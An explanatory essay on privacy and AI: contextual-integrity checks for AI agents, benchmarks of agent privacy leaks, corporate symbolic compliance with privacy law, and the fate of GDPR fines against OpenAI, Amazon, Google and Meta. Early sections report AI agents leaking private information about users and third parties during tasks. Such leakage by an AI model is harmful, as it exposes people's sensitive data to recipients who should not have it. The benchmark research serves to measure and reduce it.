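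Suppose a woman asks her AI agent to tell her manager that she will miss Thursday's meeting. The agent searches her mail and finds a letter from a psychiatric clinic about an appointment that morning. Before the agent sends anything, a checking program could fill in the five parameters of contextual integrity. The woman is the subject, her agent is the sender and her manager is the recipient. The types of information are her absence and the clinic's name. The transmission principle is what employees normally tell an employer about an absence. Under that norm, the agent may say that she will be away without naming the clinic. If the recipient were her doctor, the agent could send the whole letter.

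The program would have to repeat the check at every tool call and consider what the recipient could infer. A weekly absence at the same hour may suggest therapy even if no message mentions a clinic. *PrivacyFlow* (2026) proposes a defence based on analysing information flows. It criticises an earlier approach for judging each piece of information in isolation and ignoring such inferences.

Researchers have built several benchmarks to measure how well agents respect these norms. According to *PrivacyFlow*, the 2025 benchmark AgentDAM put sensitive data in the agent's instructions and counted any use of that data as a leak, regardless of who received it. An agent could therefore fail for telling a doctor about a patient's symptoms. Later benchmarks take more account of the recipient.

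*CI-Work* (2026) tested agents on 125 office scenarios. Depending on the model, they violated privacy norms in anywhere from 15.8% of scenarios (DeepSeek-R1) to 50.9% (Grok-3). Agents leaked more to superiors than to subordinates, and generally more to colleagues than to outsiders. The models seem to distinguish between people inside and outside a company, but sharing information with a colleague can also be inappropriate. DeepSeek-R1 and Grok-3 date from early 2025, so the percentages are a poor guide to the agents people use now.

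Newer agents still make such mistakes. *AgentCIScope* (2026) opens with an example in which a personnel manager asked an agent running on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to send an update about a job candidate using information from Gmail and Google Docs, and the agent committed a privacy violation. Across the benchmark, agents protected credit card numbers and other explicit identifiers far better than contextual details such as personal preferences. A simple filter can recognise a card number by its format, but whether a preference is sensitive depends on who is asking.

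Repeating each task five times raised the leakage rate by 4 to 19 percentage points. A test that runs each task once therefore understates the risk from an agent that does the same job every day. Because an agent that sends nothing will never leak, designers also have to measure whether the necessary information arrives, as *CI-Work* does.

An AI agent with access to a user's mailbox can see information about people who never chose to use the agent. A sister's diagnosis or a friend's divorce may be in the same thread as the message the user wants answered. If designers consider only the user's privacy, her permission will seem sufficient in every case. *IDP-Bench* (2026) tests models on situations that involve several people's information. Earlier benchmarks sometimes included such situations but did not separate them from other cases.

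Herrmann (2024), in *Comparing Socio-technical Design Principles with Guidelines for Human-centered AI*, goes further and proposes that people whom an AI system affects indirectly should be able to shape or even veto its results. An agent could hardly ask everyone mentioned in a mailbox for permission before each reply, but it could treat the diagnosis as the sister's information and ask the user before sharing it. This check would not help Ben, whom the police detained because of another man's tattoo, since none of the photographs that passed from one company to another were of him.

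## Why do companies' privacy commitments weaken in practice?

An AI agent will ask before sharing a sister's diagnosis only if someone at the company decides to build that check and engineers find time for it. Large technology companies employ many people whose job is to get such checks built, but researchers who have interviewed these employees disagree about how much influence they have.

### From legal text to product

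Suppose the clinic's AI supplier, which trains its own models on patients' messages, sincerely wants to follow the GDPR's rule on using only the data it needs. The rule might pass through the company as follows:

1. A lawyer has to decide how much data a company "needs" to train a model, because the GDPR gives no figure.
2. She writes a policy of keeping messages "as long as necessary to provide and improve the service". The word "improve" now covers training.
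3. A product manager fills in an assessment form. One question is whether the company limits the data it keeps, and he ticks yes because it has a policy on this.
4. He files a ticket asking engineers to delete each message after 30 days. It joins a queue behind features that customers have requested.
5. An engineer eventually writes the code. It clears the main database but not the copy in the training data, which the ticket didn't mention.

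Everyone has done roughly what the previous document required, and the supplier can show a policy, a completed form and a closed ticket, but the messages still end up in the model. Although this example is invented, lawyers and engineers have described something similar in interviews for most of these steps.

### How organisations shape the law they must obey

The legal scholar Lauren Edelman studied a similar gap in American employment law. The Civil Rights Act bans discrimination at work, yet substantial inequality remained fifty years after Congress passed it. As Waldman (2020) describes in *Privacy Law's False Promise*, Edelman argued that employers had helped to determine the meaning of the law that was supposed to control them. She called this legal endogeneity.

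The process starts with a vague law. The Act did not define discrimination, so personnel managers and company lawyers had to decide what compliance meant, and they saw their main task as protecting the employer from lawsuits. They wrote anti-discrimination policies, appointed diversity officers and set up complaints procedures. These measures can help, but a company can appoint a diversity officer and give her no power, or run a complaints board that rejects every claim. Such a company practises symbolic compliance, adopting the forms of compliance while changing little of what it does.

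Courts complete the process by treating employers' own procedures as evidence of compliance. In 1986 the US Supreme Court suggested that a good complaints procedure could help shield an employer from liability for sexual harassment, and in 1998 it made this a formal defence. Edelman found that judges at first only mentioned such procedures, but later treated them as evidence about whether discrimination had occurred. Eventually some judges cleared employers simply for having them, by which time employers had largely designed the standard they were judged by.

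Ari Waldman, a law professor trained in sociology, argues that privacy law is also weakening in practice. The GDPR requires "unambiguous" consent for ordinary data and "explicit" consent for sensitive data such as health records, but does not spell out the difference. It is concerned with risks to the people whose data a company uses, while the industry guides and seminars Waldman reviewed dealt mostly with risks to the company, such as fines and lawsuits. From that perspective, an impact assessment is a document to keep for the company's defence, and software vendors sell templates for it. Waldman accepts that the threat of a fine of 4% of global revenue gets executives' attention.

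Outside checks can become symbolic too. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US federal privacy regulator, has required companies including Google and Facebook to submit regular assessments by an independent expert. Waldman objects that these assessments rest on assertions, whereas an auditor examines the evidence herself. Even a real audit may not be enough, because safety audits in other industries have sometimes become box-ticking and given people false security, as Mökander (2023) warns in *Auditing of AI*.

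Other scholars are less worried about vague rules. Margot Kaminski argues that guidance from European regulators gradually clarifies the GDPR's terms, and Daniel Solove and Woodrow Hartzog think lawyers can learn a good deal from the FTC's past settlements. Waldman replies that companies adopt their own interpretations long before a regulator rules, since the FTC has averaged only about ten privacy cases a year.

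He also thinks the last stage, in which courts and regulators defer to companies, is incomplete in privacy law. *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* supports both points, since enforcement officials accepted the company's explanation but the EU Court of Justice later required more.

### What engineers and lawyers told Waldman

Waldman's earlier article, *Designing Without Privacy* (2018), is about the people who turn policies into products. It reports on interviews from 2016 and 2017 with nearly 80 technologists and 14 lawyers at private firms, concentrating on the technologists with experience of high-tech companies. Waldman found about a third of his interviewees through other interviewees, and he does not claim that they represent the whole industry.

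Many of the technologists equated privacy with telling users what happens to their data, or with security. "My job was to prevent us from getting hacked," said an engineer who had worked at LinkedIn. Encryption protects data from thieves, but it doesn't limit what the company does with that data.

Eleven interviewees remembered hearing about privacy only when they joined the company, in one case during a five-minute talk. At one start-up, privacy problems went into the engineering queue, where speed and functionality took priority. Several engineers had never met a privacy specialist at work and settled privacy questions by intuition.

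The lawyers also had little direct contact with the engineers. Most outside lawyers learned how a client used data from its in-house counsel or chief technology officer. One said she wrote privacy policies for the FTC because nobody else read them. In-house lawyers often waited for engineers to bring them problems, so they could miss privacy problems that the engineers didn't recognise.

Google created a dedicated privacy team in 2010 after several privacy failures. Former employees told Waldman that the team concentrated on security and typically reviewed products at the end of the design process. One remembered a manager saying that "privacy checked the boxes", so the project could go ahead. These are a few people's memories of the years up to 2016 and may not describe how Google works now.

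Waldman then spent nearly four years on fieldwork for his book *Industry Unbound*. He conducted 125 interviews, according to Paul Ohm's 2022 review for Jotwell, and embedded himself in three unnamed companies, according to ZDNET. He concludes that technology companies are "coercive bureaucracies", which turn the work of even employees committed to privacy towards collecting data. Managers can cut a privacy team's budget, for example, or isolate it from the people who design products. Ohm highlights a subtler pressure, which Waldman calls the "access trap". Privacy specialists save their objections for the worst cases because managers may stop inviting them to decision-making meetings if they object to everything.

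Routine can also weaken privacy commitments. According to *Privacy, Practice, and Performance*, people who regularly complete impact assessments come to think that privacy law requires filling out documents. If that is right, an employee can take part in symbolic compliance without knowing it.

### Privacy officers with real influence

Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan had earlier reached a more hopeful conclusion in *Privacy on the Books and on the Ground*. They interviewed American chief privacy officers whom others in the field regarded as leaders. The officers saw legal rules as a minimum and talked about meeting customers' expectations and keeping their trust. Bamberger and Mulligan then extended the research to Germany, France, Spain and the UK, with more than 100 interviews in all.

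In an interview with Solove about the resulting book, they say the strongest companies each had a senior privacy officer with access to the board. These officers spent much of their time dealing with regulators, campaigners and their counterparts elsewhere. Other privacy staff worked inside the business units, where they could influence products during design.

Bamberger and Mulligan's main example is Yahoo. In 2004 the company gave the Chinese government information that identified the journalist Shi Tao, who went to prison as a result. Several years later, Yahoo fought the US National Security Agency's demands for customers' information in a secret court. Bamberger and Mulligan say that the law had not changed in between, but that Yahoo had given its privacy staff more power and resources. However, Yahoo had also been through lawsuits and a hostile congressional hearing, so it is hard to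 say how much of the change was due to the staff.

Bamberger and Mulligan may disagree with Waldman partly because of whom the researchers interviewed. A chief privacy officer knows what policies she has issued but may overestimate how many engineers follow them. Waldman thinks the officers' vision is sincere but has not spread through their companies. But Bamberger and Mulligan also interviewed engineers and others at the same companies, so the choice of interviewees probably doesn't fully explain the disagreement.

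Outside pressure seems to matter too. German law had long required companies to appoint data protection officers, but the officers interviewed said they had gained power only in recent years. Mulligan and Bamberger, in *Why Are German and U.S. Practices so Similar*, attribute the change to higher fines, bad publicity and new laws on data breaches. These developments also strengthened consumer groups and works councils, the bodies that represent employees within German companies. Waldman agrees that companies that have faced strong regulatory action do better at building privacy into their products.

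His evidence about Google complicates this. A former engineer recalled that after Chinese hackers broke into Google's servers and the FTC took action over its social network Buzz, managers told staff not to let either happen again. Staff took this mostly as a lesson about security. Pressure may therefore make a company better at avoiding the event it fears, and a data breach is more visible than an unwelcome inference about a user.

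The two bodies of research also seem to disagree about vague law. In Edelman's theory, vagueness lets companies weaken a rule. But Bamberger and Mulligan found that American privacy officers, who worked with a loose and changing idea of privacy, had more influence than French ones, whose regulators had traditionally defined it for them. French companies tended to treat privacy as a matter of ticking boxes. Both findings could hold if a vague rule gives power to whoever interprets it, who may be a senior privacy officer with the board's support or a lawyer whose only task is to avoid being sued. Five countries are too few to test this properly, and an officer's influence is not a direct measure of how well customers' data are protected.

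Neither side tested a further condition, which is whether the privacy officer's advice threatens the company's income. Yahoo could resist the National Security Agency without changing how it made money from its users. But an officer who told an advertising company to stop tracking people would be asking it to change how it makes money.

### What stops people who build AI

In *Responsible AI Practices*, a 2025 conference paper, Ruster reviews research on the people who build AI systems and finds four common barriers to responsible work: a belief that technology is neutral, a lack of power to act, the division of work into separate modules, and organisational culture. Much of this fieldwork took place before chatbots became widespread.

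In a study by David Widder and colleagues, software engineers identified a wide range of ethical problems without a checklist but had difficulty acting on them. Some could not afford to lose their income, and others feared for their future careers or needed the job to keep a visa. Waldman, by contrast, describes engineers who barely thought about privacy, a problem that calls for a different remedy. Training could help engineers notice problems, but it would do little for those who already notice them and are afraid to speak.

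Dividing the work makes it easier to leave a problem to someone else. Widder and Dawn Nafus found that AI developers readily acknowledged harms but regarded addressing them as someone else's job. For instance, researchers who train a model to detect depression may think the software company that buys it is responsible for its use in hiring. That company may assume the researchers have already dealt with privacy.

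Incentives also work against responsible practice. Bogdana Rakova and colleagues interviewed practitioners whose work on responsible AI often went unrecognised or was effectively voluntary. Another team found that developers in start-ups had ethical concerns but set them aside because they were "just" building a prototype, even though early versions influence the final product.

Forms and checklists can still help in these conditions. Michael Madaio and colleagues found that a fairness checklist could give individual employees more power to raise problems, but that it worked best when it fitted the team's existing process and the organisation's culture supported it.

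Most of these studies concern AI ethics in general, and their findings may not all apply to privacy. A privacy specialist in Europe can cite a law with large fines, while a colleague worried about some other social effect of a product may be able to cite only the company's principles.

### Do published principles replace regulation?

Critics call it "ethics washing" when a company publishes ethical principles to look responsible, and perhaps to keep regulators away, but changes little in practice. Computer Weekly's *AI experts question tech industry's ethical commitments* describes a flood of such principles since about 2018. The researcher Luke Munn calls them "toothless" because nothing happens to a company that ignores them. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute adds that hardly anyone opposes fairness or privacy in the abstract. Disagreements start when a company has to give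 up some profit or accuracy to achieve them.

The problem is older than AI. Ruster cites a study of America's 1,000 largest companies as of 1994, which found that most had adopted inexpensive measures such as ethics codes but varied widely in whether they put them into practice. Privacy policies are a more direct example of principles offered in place of regulation. Waldman notes that companies first published them voluntarily, hoping to avoid new laws. Legislators later made these policies compulsory, adopting a form that industry had developed for its own purposes.

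The best defence of corporate principles is that they give employees and critics something to invoke. Alex Hanna, research director of the Distributed AI Research Institute, told Computer Weekly that Google's AI principles did not stop it from taking contracts with the Israeli government. But because Google had published them, workers who opposed the contracts could use them to organise. Wachter admired those workers but thought it was a policy failure that anyone had to risk their career this way.

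Privacy promises are easier to enforce when they are specific. American companies may not deceive their customers, and Waldman considers this the clearest rule in the FTC's privacy work. A company that promises to delete chats after 30 days and keeps them has said something false, and a regulator can prove it. It would be much harder to prove that a company had broken a promise to "respect your privacy".

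### When privacy is a selling point

Some companies make privacy part of what they sell. Apple advertises its iPhones as protecting privacy. Waldman counts its location-tracking alerts as a bright spot, along with the Signal messaging app, the DuckDuckGo search engine and the Firefox browser, but he calls them exceptions. Cohere's sealed service for business customers suggests there is also a market for private AI, at least among buyers who can negotiate.

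Customers often can't tell whether they are getting the privacy they were promised. Snapchat became popular by offering photos and videos that disappeared within seconds. Users had to set a time limit on each one before sending it, which made it seem that they controlled how long it lasted. But recipients could save what they received in several ways, and until October 2013 the app stored videos in an unprotected part of the phone. By the time the FTC brought a complaint in 2014, Snapchat had attracted people who cared about privacy without giving them much of it.

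Privacy also costs some sellers more than others. A company that earns its money from phones can promise to collect less data without giving up its main business, but one that sells targeted advertising cannot. A customer who pays for privacy is mostly buying it for herself, so, as in the spillover model, the seller has little commercial reason to protect other people whose information her data reveals.

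### Bad faith and ordinary incentives

Companies that break their privacy promises are sometimes simply dishonest, but it can be difficult to tell from the product. When Pokémon Go came out, players who signed in through Google gave the game full access to their Google accounts, including their email. The developers said this was a mistake. Uber left code on phones after people deleted its app so that it could recognise the phones later. This helped it catch drivers who kept creating fake accounts, but it also let Uber identify people who thought they had left. Waldman describes Uber's design as malicious, although the company had at least one legitimate reason for it.

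Waldman thinks greed explains only part of what he saw, because many of the employees he met sincerely wanted to protect privacy. Ohm's review for Jotwell describes a similar case at Facebook, which hired four prominent privacy advocates after the Cambridge Analytica scandal. All four had been fierce critics of the company, but early evidence suggested that they had little success in changing its direction. If a company promotes product managers for growth, and privacy staff can only advise them, growth will usually take priority even if the privacy staff remain committed.

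Waldman's idea of a coercive bureaucracy covers both deliberate obstruction and neglect that may not be intended to harm anyone. A manager might cut the privacy team's budget to silence it, while an engineer might leave a deletion ticket in the queue because a launch is due. A patient whose message stays in the training data is no better off if the cause was neglect, but an investigator would need different evidence. Emails may show that the manager understood the problem and chose to ignore it, while the only record of the engineer's neglect may be an old ticket that nobody closed.

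Replacing a dishonest manager may help if dishonesty caused the problem, but a successor with the same growth targets is likely to leave the same privacy problems unresolved. Executives are still responsible because they choose the targets and decide whether a privacy specialist can delay a launch.

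## What happens to privacy fines against AI companies?

Executives might set different targets if misusing personal data cost their companies enough. The GDPR allows very large fines, but a company can challenge a fine in court and often pays nothing in the meantime.

Only one European authority has fined a company over the launch of a generative AI product. In November 2024 Italy fined OpenAI €15 million for the way it had launched ChatGPT two years earlier. In March 2026 a court in Rome annulled the fine without deciding whether OpenAI had broken the law.

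### Italy's case against OpenAI

On 20 March 2023, a bug in ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other people's chats and exposed names, email addresses, billing details and partial card information of paying subscribers. OpenAI fixed the bug the same day and emailed the 440 Italian users affected, according to Chiara (2025), in *Italian DPA Fines OpenAI for GDPR Non-Compliance*. Ten days after the breach, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, temporarily banned OpenAI from using Italian users' data.

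The Garante suspended the ban on 11 April, on several conditions. OpenAI had to publish a privacy notice that also covered people who had never used ChatGPT, and give people a way to have their data corrected or deleted. It could no longer cite its contract with users as the legal basis for training. It also had to plan age checks and run an information campaign in the Italian media, after agreeing the content with the Garante. OpenAI changed its product within weeks, but ran a short campaign that the Garante had not approved.

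The Garante opened formal proceedings on 26 January 2024 and reached its decision on 2 November. It found that:

- OpenAI had reported the data breach only to the Irish authority, assuming that the Irish would tell the others;
- it could not show that it had chosen a legal basis for training before it launched ChatGPT;
- its privacy policy was only in English, was hard to find before signing up, and did not explain to users or anyone else how it trained its models on their data;
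- it had no age checks when the Garante imposed the ban;
- it had not carried out the information campaign as ordered.

OpenAI replied that it had not expected so many users and had not aimed the service at Italy. It also pointed to research papers and blog posts it had published since 2019 about its training data. The Garante answered that OpenAI had not explained why ordinary people would be expected to look at them.

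The Garante did not decide whether legitimate interests, the legal basis OpenAI relied on, could justify training a model on personal data. It found only that OpenAI's documents did not prove that the company had settled that question in time.

The Garante took OpenAI's improvements into account when it set the €15 million fine, which was 1.58% of the company's 2023 turnover. It also ordered a six-month campaign on radio, television and the internet and in newspapers, using this power for the first time. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) questions whether the fine was proportionate but considers the findings difficult to contest.

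The Garante left the Irish authority to decide whether legitimate interests could justify the training and whether ChatGPT's false statements about people breached the GDPR's accuracy rule. It regarded both as continuing problems, and by then OpenAI had an establishment in Ireland.

### How the one-stop-shop chooses a regulator

The GDPR normally puts one authority in charge of a company's cross-border cases, an arrangement known as the one-stop-shop. Suppose a woman in Milan complains to the Garante about a chatbot that people use throughout the EU. The case would proceed roughly as follows:

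1. The Garante checks whether the case is cross-border. It is if the company uses the data through establishments in several EU countries, or through a single one but in a way that substantially affects people in several.
2. The authority in the country of the company's main or only establishment takes the lead. For many large American technology companies, this is Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC).
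3. The DPC investigates and sends a draft decision to the Garante and the other authorities concerned, which can object to it.
4. If they cannot agree, the EDPB settles the dispute with a binding decision. In a case about WhatsApp, it made the DPC impose a much higher fine than the DPC had proposed.
5. The DPC issues the final decision.

The Garante could still act alone if the case concerned only Italy, if people needed urgent protection, or if the DPC declined to take it. If a company has no establishment in the EU, it has no lead authority, so each country's authority can act on behalf of people in that country. OpenAI was in this position when the Garante banned ChatGPT.

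OpenAI registered an Irish company on 24 March 2023, four days after the data breach. Registration alone did not bring OpenAI into the one-stop-shop, because an establishment must carry on real activity. The DPC formally recognised the Irish company as OpenAI's EU establishment on 15 February 2024, less than three weeks after the Garante opened its proceedings.

The Garante thought it could still rule on breaches that had ended by that date, so it kept those and sent the continuing ones to the Irish regulator.

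### Why the court annulled the fine

OpenAI challenged the decision on ten grounds. In March 2025 the court suspended the fine, on condition that OpenAI provided a guarantee from a bank or insurer for the full €15 million. A year later, in the judgment of the Tribunale di Roma (2026), a single judge accepted the first ground, that the Garante had no power to decide the case. She annulled the whole decision and did not rule on the other nine grounds, which included challenges to the alleged breaches and the size of the fine.

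The judge relied on a 2019 EDPB opinion about companies whose main establishment changes during a case. If a company opens its first EU establishment while a case is pending, the authority handling the case must pass it to the new lead authority. Only a final decision ends this duty. The Garante had not reached one by 15 February 2024, so in the judge's view it should have sent everything to the Irish authority.

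The Garante argued that the opinion covered only continuing breaches, citing a passage that describes its subject as "mainly" such breaches. The judge replied that "mainly" does not mean "only". A 2024 report by the EDPB's own ChatGPT taskforce gave the Garante's reading some support, since it mentioned transferring cases about breaches of a "continuing or continuous nature".

The judge also objected to the Garante's approach on practical grounds, because lawyers can disagree about whether a breach is over. If a company failed to choose a legal basis before launch, for example, one could say that the breach happened on launch day or that it lasted as long as the company had no legal basis. A court would have to settle such questions before it knew which authority should have decided them. Several authorities could also end up handling parts of the same case. The judge noted that other European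 authorities had transferred their OpenAI files to Ireland.

The Italian law firm ADVANT Nctm, in *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026), expects Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) to take up the charges. The legal scholar Theodore Christakis and the lawyer Giulio Monga doubt that it can. In *Establish, Then Escape?* (2026), they argue that the DPC's power comes from OpenAI's Irish establishment, which didn't exist until after the conduct had ended. For example, the 72-hour deadline for OpenAI to report the data breach passed before it registered its Irish company. If they are right, the judgment ended Italy's power over the case without transferring it to another authority.

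They illustrate the danger with DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot developer with no EU establishment, which about a dozen European authorities are investigating. If DeepSeek opened an office in one EU country and gained recognition there a month before the first fine, the Rome court's reasoning would require every other authority to give up its case. The new lead authority might have no power over what DeepSeek had done earlier.

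The judge's rule makes it easier to predict which authority is in charge, because that depends only on whether a final decision came before recognition. But the EDPB had also wanted to avoid cases in which no authority regards itself as the lead, and the judge did not explain how the DPC could rule on conduct from before 2024. Letting authorities keep the cases they had opened before a company settled in the EU could be just as predictable, since the opening date would decide the matter. Under that rule, the Garante would have kept this case. But a company with an Irish head office might still have to defend itself before a dozen authorities at once, which the one-stop-shop exists to prevent.

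The gap is a serious risk, but it has not yet been established. Christakis and Monga call the law unsettled and suggest that the EU Court of Justice may need to clarify it. The dates also do not prove that OpenAI set up in Ireland to avoid the fine. It registered its Irish company before the Italian ban, and European authorities had been pressing AI developers to establish themselves in the EU.

In June 2026, the Garante could still appeal to the Court of Cassation, Italy's highest civil court, according to PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed*, but no appeal appears to have been reported by early December. In September, imgpress' *La Cassazione rafforza i poteri del Garante privacy* (2026) described three rulings in which the Court of Cassation made it harder to overturn the Garante's decisions because of missed procedural deadlines. Those rulings may help the Garante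 in other cases, but they don't address which country's authority is competent.

Authorities in Spain, Poland, France and several German states had also investigated ChatGPT. Soon after the Italian fine, a representative of another European authority said its decision on OpenAI was ready. But when the Rome court ruled, no other authority had published a final decision about ChatGPT's launch.

### Fines that courts send back or hold up

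Days before the Rome judgment, a court in Luxembourg annulled a much larger fine for a different reason. Luxembourg's authority had fined Amazon €746 million in 2021 for targeting advertisements without proper consent. The court largely agreed that Amazon had broken the GDPR. But the authority had imposed the fine without assessing whether Amazon had been at least negligent, as the EU Court of Justice requires, and without properly assessing whether the amount was proportionate.

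The Luxembourg authority can reassess the case, so Amazon may still have to pay. The authority needs evidence of how the company came to break the rules, such as internal emails, for a new fine to be upheld in court.

In Ireland, companies do not yet have to pay most of their fines. The Irish Times' *Why it may take years for Google to pay* (2026) reported that by September 2026 the DPC had imposed about €4.5 billion in fines, but companies had paid barely €20 million, less than 0.5%. The main reason is that a court must confirm an Irish fine before it becomes payable, so a company that appeals can keep its money until the case ends. Meta's €1.2 billion fine for sending Europeans' data to the United States, the largest under the GDPR, was still before the Irish courts in mid-2026.

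The Italian court handled this better by making OpenAI provide a guarantee, which would have let the Garante collect the money at once if it had won. A similar rule in Ireland would still let companies appeal, but it would remove one benefit of appealing just to delay payment.

noyb, a privacy campaign group based in Vienna, cites a slightly older figure of 0.6% collected as evidence that the DPC has "de facto not enforced the GDPR against US Big Tech". That puts too much of the blame on the DPC, which did impose the fines and cannot collect them before the courts have finished. The time the DPC takes to reach a decision is better evidence for noyb's criticism.

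In September 2026, Ireland's Data Protection Commission fined Google €403 million over its use of people's location data, in eight separate fines for eight breaches. Some of the complaints dated from 2018. Rudl (2026), in *Nur 400 Millionen Strafe für Googles jahrelangen Rechtsbruch*, puts the wait at almost a decade and blames Ireland's persistent enforcement problem. Google had already changed several of its practices before the decision. In November it challenged the fine in the Irish High Court (*Google challenges €403m fine over processing of user location data*, The Irish Times, 2026), so the final outcome could take several more years.

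Europe-wide totals can hide these differences. PPC Land reports that almost 40% of the €7.1 billion in GDPR fines announced since 2018 "has been either annulled or is actively contested", under a headline saying that this money "never existed". But a fine under appeal still exists, and the company may eventually pay all of it. The Amazon and OpenAI fines together make up about 11% of the total, and even Amazon's may be reimposed in some form.

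Fines are also rare, with only 1.3% of GDPR cases between 2018 and 2023 ending in one. That figure alone does not show that enforcement is weak, because a company may resolve a minor complaint by sending a person the data they asked for.

### Fines outside the one-stop-shop

Italy has continued to fine AI companies in cases where it did not have to wait for Ireland. In July 2026 the Garante fined Character Technologies, the American company behind the Character.AI chatbots, €158,000. According to Radiocor's *Sanzione Garante Privacy per Character.AI, criticita' protezione dati e minori*, the company had given users inadequate information, completed its impact assessment late and protected children poorly. It had also been late in appointing an EU representative. The GDPR requires a representative only from companies without an establishment in the EU, so the one-stop-shop probably did not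 apply.

The Garante had earlier fined Luka, the American developer of the companion chatbot Replika, €5 million. As with ChatGPT, it first ordered a temporary halt to the use of Italian users' data, in February 2023, and fined the company two years later. These cases show that an authority can penalise a generative AI company that has no EU head office. But the Character.AI fine was only about 1% of OpenAI's, and the Garante could have faced the same difficulty with Luka or Character.AI as with OpenAI if the company had gained recognition in another EU country before the decision.

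Clearview AI shows the opposite problem, where an authority can clearly impose a fine but may be unable to collect it. This American company built a face recognition service from photographs it had copied from the web, and the Garante fined it €20 million in 2022. Because Clearview has no EU establishment, no lead authority could take the case away from Italy. But a company with no European office may also have no European bank account or property for an authority to seize. If it refuses to pay, the authority may have to ask a court in the company's home country to enforce the fine, with no guarantee of success.

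The largest recent Italian fine was against Meta's Irish company. On 14 November 2026 the Garante announced that it had fined the company €805 million because Facebook's Android app had looked through photos and videos on people's phones, without valid consent, to suggest what they might post. Xinhua's *Italy fines Meta 805 mln euros over access to Android users' data* (2026) reports that the investigation began in July 2025 after a complaint from a consumer centre in Bolzano. The Garante took about 16 months, compared with the eight years or more that the DPC took in Google's case.

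Meta is based in Ireland for GDPR purposes, but the Garante relied on Article 122 of Italy's Privacy Code. That article implements separate EU rules on electronic communications, to which the GDPR's one-stop-shop does not apply. Article 122 requires informed consent for access to information stored on a phone, even if the data never leave the phone and nobody suffers damage. The Garante therefore did not have to prove what Meta had done with the photos afterwards.

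Rijo (2026) reports in *Meta can halve Italy's €805m Facebook fine by complying, decision shows* that the Garante started from €700 million and added €105 million because of Meta's conduct, against a legal maximum of €6.84 billion. Meta has 60 days to switch the feature off by default and ask for consent separately, and it can halve the fine by complying. This gives Meta a reason to change the app now instead of waiting for the courts, as Irish fines encourage it to do. But Meta plans to appeal, according to the Milwaukee Sun's *Meta to appeal Italy's €805 million fine over user photos*, so this fine too may go unpaid for some time.

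Article 122 would be of limited use against much AI training. It covers access to a person's phone or computer, but a developer that trains on chats already stored on its own servers doesn't need to access the device again. For that training, the Garante would have to use the GDPR and, if the developer had its main establishment in Dublin, let the DPC lead.

### When a company has escaped

By Bovens's definition, a company is accountable only if it can face consequences. Whether an unpaid fine meets that test depends on why the company has not paid.

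| What happens to the fine | Example | What remains of the judgement | Can the company still face a penalty? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay | Google's €403 million | The DPC's findings, which Google disputes | Yes, if the courts confirm the fine |
| Annulment because the wrong authority decided | OpenAI's €15 million | Nothing binding | Only if Italy wins an appeal or another authority can act |
| Annulment of the penalty | Amazon's €746 million | Most of the findings | Yes, after a new assessment |
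| Reversal on substance | None of the fines above | A court's finding that the company did not break the law | No, for the conduct the court cleared |
| Refusal to pay | A company with nothing in the EU to seize | The authority's findings | Only if a foreign court helps |

A company that wins on the merits has not escaped accountability, because it has answered the charges before a court that could have ruled against it. Amazon has not escaped accountability so far either. A company that refuses to pay escapes the fine if the authority cannot collect it, but the finding may still damage its reputation or help people who sue it for damages.

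Delay is harder to classify. Google may still pay the full amount, so it remains accountable in Bovens's sense. But after eight years, the executives who approved the practices may have left, and the company has been able to use both the data and the money. At some point, such a delay becomes a partial escape from accountability, even if the company eventually loses.

OpenAI comes closest to avoiding accountability entirely. It had to explain itself in response to two requests for information and at a hearing, and it changed ChatGPT under pressure from the Garante. But no binding finding about how it launched the product remains, and it has paid no fine. If the DPC can and does take up the charges, the Rome judgment will have caused only another delay. If it cannot, OpenAI will have avoided a ruling on them because the Garante took nine months too long to decide.

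## What can regulators change without a fine?

OpenAI changed ChatGPT within weeks of the temporary ban in Italy, and those changes were in place when a court annulled Italy's fine against the company.

Without issuing a fine, regulators can advise a company privately before it launches a product, ask it to stop using certain data, seek an urgent court order, or make it delete a model. The private methods tend to be the fastest, but they give the public the least information to check.

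### Advice before launch

Ireland's DPC calls its private dealings with companies supervision. The Data Protection Commission's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) describes this as a voluntary process, distinct from a formal inquiry, that lets the DPC influence a product before it uses any personal data. For a new chatbot feature, it might go as follows:

1. The company tells the DPC what it plans and hands over its impact assessment. If it relies on legitimate interests, it also explains why it thinks they outweigh people's rights.
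2. DPC staff question the company and look for risks.
3. They make recommendations, such as a clearer notice or a shorter storage period.
4. The company changes the feature, postpones it or launches it anyway.
5. If the DPC is still worried, it can open a formal inquiry or ask a court to stop the use of the data.

Supervision usually ends with advice, whereas a formal inquiry ends with a decision on whether the company broke the law, and possibly a fine. A company can reject the advice, but the regulator may then investigate.

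Between 2021 and 2025, Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) dealt with about 180 AI products and services in this way. The companies included Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, TikTok and X (Data Protection Commission, 2026), as well as DeepSeek, although it has no EU establishment. This work is growing, and according to Linkomies in *Ireland DPC prioritises AI and prepares to issue a report*, AI now accounts for 25% of the DPC's dealings with controllers. Generative AI makes up 79% of that, or about a fifth of the total.

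Transparency was an issue in 72% of the decisions by the DPC's supervision unit (Woollacott, 2026, *Ireland's DPC reports a 'significant' increase in AI-related engagements*). "Decisions" probably means recommendations, since most of the cases ended that way. The DPC told companies that they must inform people before using their data, and that explaining it afterwards does not make up for failing to do so. It also criticised notices that were hard to find or that described features people did not use. Some companies had withheld information for reasons they considered legitimate, such as to avoid helping fraudsters evade detection.

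The DPC says it secured "significant improvements" in transparency, data minimisation, the legal basis for using data and the protection of children. But it is judging its own work, and the number of products it reviewed does not show how many companies took its advice. The 72% may mean that AI companies are especially bad at explaining themselves, or only that a poor notice is the easiest fault to spot when reviewing documents.

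### Meta's pause and X's day in court

In May 2024 Meta told its European users that it would train AI on the public posts and comments of adults on Facebook and Instagram. It relied on legitimate interests as its legal basis, so it would use people's posts unless they objected. The campaign group noyb filed complaints in 11 countries. In June, 12 days before the planned start, Meta agreed to the DPC's request to pause.

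The pause lasted nearly a year. Meanwhile, the DPC asked the EDPB for a common European position. This led to Opinion 28/2024, which also explains when a model counts as anonymous. Meta returned in 2025 with clearer notices, a simpler objection form, more time to object, and filters on both the training data and the model's output. It started training on 27 May 2025, and the DPC asked it to report in October on how well the safeguards worked.

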